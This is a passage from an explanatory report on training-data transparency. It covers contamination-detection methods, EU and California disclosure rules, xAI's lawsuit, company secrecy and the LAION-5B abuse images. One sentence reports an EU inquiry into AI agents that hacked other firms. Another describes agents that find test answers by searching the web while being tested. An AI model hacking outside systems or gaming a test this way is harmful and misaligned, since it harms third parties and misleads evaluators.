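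The figures need some caution because a match doesn't have to include the answer. Contributors are asked to have the system check the question in question-answering tests and the passage in tests of language understanding. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so its 40% figure in DCLM may partly reflect copies of Wikipedia articles.

### Testing models with closed data

When nobody outside a company can search the training data, researchers have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. One method compares a model's scores on the original test and a reworded version. A large drop suggests the model memorised the original wording, though it could also mean the new version is harder.

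Another method uses the order of a test's questions. A model that was not trained on the test should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A researcher can compare the probability the model gives the published order with those it gives to, say, 99 random orders. For a model that was not trained on the test, the published order would rank first by luck 1 time in 100, so the rate of false alarms is known, at least when the order of the questions is arbitrary. The rate of misses is much harder to establish, because the training data may contain the questions in a different order, or too rarely for the model to memorize their order.

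*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) compiles results from several contamination studies and lists XNLI as contaminated for seven of ten models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. The three it lists as clean are older versions from the same families. Newer training data may be more likely to contain the test, or the earlier studies may have been less likely to detect it.

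Searchable corpora could help settle such questions, because researchers could test a detection method on models whose training data they can search and count its false positives and false negatives. They have no comparable way to check the method's results on closed models.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that search the web while taking a test and may come across the answers there. This kind of contamination doesn't involve training data, so a search of the training corpus would not detect it, even with a complete index.

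## How does this compare with what the major AI companies disclose?

In their 2023 papers, Piktus and colleagues argued for inspecting training data. They did not make a case against any company, so judging OpenAI or Google by their standard goes beyond what they wrote.

Developers can be open about training data to very different degrees. This table runs from least to most open:

| What the developer offers | What an outsider can learn | Example |
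|---|---|---|
| No description | Only what the model's behaviour suggests | GPT-4, almost (2023) |
| General description | The broad kinds of text | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
| List of sources | Which collections went in, and often how much of each | GPT-3 (2020) |
| Search access | Whether a name, sentence or test question is there | ROOTS, while its search tool worked |
| Full download | Anything a program can count or a person can read | C4, the Pile |

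BigScience was open in several of these ways. It published a list of the datasets in ROOTS, let anyone search the text, and gave approved researchers the full files. The search tool has since stopped working, so most people now have only the list.

The best kind of access also depends on the user. A laboratory can do most with a full download, but a novelist checking whether her book is in a corpus would rather search it online than download terabytes of files.

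### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2020 OpenAI listed the five sources of GPT-3's training text and the number of tokens from each, though it identified two of them only as "Books1" and "Books2". For GPT-4, in March 2023, it mentioned only public data, such as internet text, and data licensed from others. The GPT-4 technical report cited competition and safety as the reasons for not disclosing how OpenAI built the dataset. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) also attributes the growing secrecy of leading companies to competition.

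### The EU's public summary

Companies now have to disclose more than OpenAI did for GPT-4. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

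Providers fill in a six-page template, which the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". For the amount of text, they tick one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. ROOTS would fall in the middle range, as would a corpus a hundred times smaller or twenty times larger. Open Future had proposed exact figures, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it objects to these broad ranges.

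Search was never the aim. The Act's preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

At first, few companies complied. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, and in March *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, still listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that had published none. More companies have since complied, probably because enforcement was approaching. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, now has 80 summaries, but it also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary for which the lab could find none.

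The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Accountability Lab, citing press reports, adds that the office is investigating compliance with the summary rule. A separate, better-known EU inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic concerns AI agents that hacked other firms, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

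### What the companies disclose

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated the day before the model's EU release. It puts the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to users' settings, and generated some of the data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

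OpenAI's description of its sources is much vaguer. It names only one public dataset, Common Crawl. Under the template, companies should list the top tenth of crawled domain names by volume of content, but OpenAI gives categories such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals" instead. It mentions only "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of other languages, whereas BigScience reported how much text ROOTS contains in each language.

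Someone who wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on a particular test would learn very little from this, because contamination varies widely between Common Crawl snapshots and OpenAI doesn't say which ones it used or what it filtered out.

The other large companies have described their data in similar terms. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, in May 2025, listed public web text, data from third parties, contractors and consenting users, and text that Anthropic generated itself. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists data that Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations". Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises this passage. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

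In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, 20 of them about data. These include whether any third party has direct access to the data and whether an outsider could rebuild the dataset from its description. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but the team had rewritten the items and added companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. The project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that companies tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquired their data and what it contains. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

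The AI Accountability Lab grades the EU summaries from A+ to F on transparency and usefulness, using a method from Blankvoort and colleagues that has 242 checks. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade covers how easily the people concerned can find and understand it.

| Company | Index score, 2025 | Summary graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
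|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | none | – | – | 4 |
| Anthropic | 46 | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ | 6 |
| Google | 41 | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 35 | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Meta | 31 | Muse Spark | C | D+ | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | Grok 4.5 | C | C | 0 |

Some companies fare very differently on the two measures. IBM has the highest score in the Index's history, but the lab found no EU summary for any of its models. xAI tied for last place in the Index, but its summary got a better usefulness grade than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The grades mostly reflect how well a company filled in a form, and even a perfect form would not let anyone look up a sentence in the training data.

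### Cohere

Cohere, where Piktus went to work on retrieval, discloses about as much as its larger competitors. In 2024 it released the weights of its Command R+ model, which lets outsiders run and test the model, but it did not release the training data. In *Please document pretraining datasets*, a request on Hugging Face, the user markding wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to find out what the data was. A ranking that markding helped to run placed Command R+ among the five least open of more than 30 models. A stored copy of the discussion has no reply from Cohere, though the company may have answered elsewhere. In September 2025 the OSAI Index (2025), another openness ranking, recorded that the model card for a later Cohere model gave no information on training data.

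Cohere has since published an EU summary, *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026). Like OpenAI's, it names no dataset except Common Crawl and lists categories instead of domain names. The first version is dated 31 July 2026, ten weeks after the model's release and two days before enforcement began. Cohere does give the number of languages, 48, and states that it stopped using its own web crawler before August 2025. The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary a C on both measures, the same as Mistral Large 3, but could not find summaries for three other Cohere models.

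There is no evidence that Piktus set or endorsed this policy, or that her views changed. She still argues for reading training data in her 2026 thesis.

### California's law and the xAI case

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of the training data for systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summaries must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to sue under its unfair competition law to enforce it.

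Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model Grok on her drawings. She might learn from a summary which datasets to check and when the company collected them, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of works.

OpenAI says in its California disclosure that it began collecting data around 2018. But in its EU summary, it dates the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. OpenAI may have used older crawls by others, but it doesn't explain the date in the EU summary.

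xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces the company to speak and to give up trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law during the case. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The decision could matter well beyond California. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts worry that it could undo other disclosure rules.

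Several AI researchers and two non-profit groups have asked the court to uphold the law. They argue in a brief, described in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), that secret training data can hide personal information and benchmark contamination, two of the main concerns in the ROOTS paper. But a high-level summary would rarely expose contamination, because leaked test questions tend to enter the data unnoticed through web crawls.

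### Reasons for secrecy

xAI gives the commercial reason most bluntly. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it calls datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later added that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect. There is something to this, since Muennighoff and colleagues found that choosing the right quarter of a dataset could make a model better.

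Controlled search would not remove this worry, and could reveal more than a list of sources. A rival could search for phrases from a thousand websites and work out from the number of matches which sites xAI had used. The rival would not get the full text or the filtering rules. A company could reveal less by answering searches with only yes or no, but then researchers could not read the passages, which was the main point of the ROOTS tool.

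Companies might understandably fear copyright claims, though they have less reason to advertise that fear. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over books. In another suit, Meta identified only nine magazine issues over 17 years as training material. A judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to the Law360 article *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

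Searchable training data would let authors check whether a company used their books. At present, an author may have to sue first and then rely on the company to identify what it used. Showing only short snippets would avoid republishing whole books, but each match could be used as evidence in a lawsuit against the company.

Privacy is a better argument for limiting access to training data than for refusing it. Piktus and her co-authors showed only redacted snippets, to respect the rights of people in the data. That was a reasonable compromise for text already on the web, but it would not be enough for ChatGPT conversations, which can identify someone even after redaction. A company could leave users' conversations out of a public index and still let people search the web text.

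OpenAI's other reason in 2023, safety, is harder to assess because the company gave so little detail. A developer could keep dangerous documents, such as instructions for making weapons, out of a search index. But it would first have to find them, and it could then also remove them from the training data.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

Publishing a dataset can do harm, but it can also help outsiders discover that harm. LAION-5B was an open dataset of nearly six billion links to images on the web, with captions. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. Because LAION had published the links, the researchers were able to find many of these images by comparing their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material.

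By then anyone could have downloaded the same links, and developers had already trained image generators on parts of the dataset. LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 released a version with 2,236 links removed, but it could not recall the copies others had made.

A text search tool would probably have missed most of these images, since captions don't always describe what an image shows. GAIA may even have made the problem slightly worse, because it listed image links from the English part of LAION-5B, and some could have led to abuse images.

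The case supports checking a dataset before release, as Piktus and her co-authors recommended, but with tools suited to images. It gives weaker support for keeping datasets closed. OpenAI states that its screening for illegal content may include the same kind of fingerprint matching, but nobody outside the company can tell how well it worked. A child-protection organisation could check a company's private data this way without the company publishing anything.

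### Open corpora

Developers that release a model's weights usually don't release its training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points in the Transparency Index, although their main models had open weights. A few developers also publish the training text. The Allen Institute for AI offers the data for its OLMo models as a full download, starting with Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens drawn mainly from the web. Its tool OLMoTrace lets people who cannot handle files of that size trace a model's output to the training text.

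Dolma does little to settle the copyright question, because most web pages are under copyright. The French company Pleias tried to avoid this problem with Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Its Pleias 1.0 models, trained on this corpus, received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness from the AI Accountability Lab. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, got the same grades.

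Common Corpus is much smaller than the training data for GPT-6 Astra, which had more than five times as much text. Repetition could make up some of the difference. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, four passes over Common Corpus would be worth about 7.4 trillion tokens of new text, though they fitted the formula to much smaller models. Repetition would not supply what openly licensed text tends to lack, such as recent novels and most current journalism.
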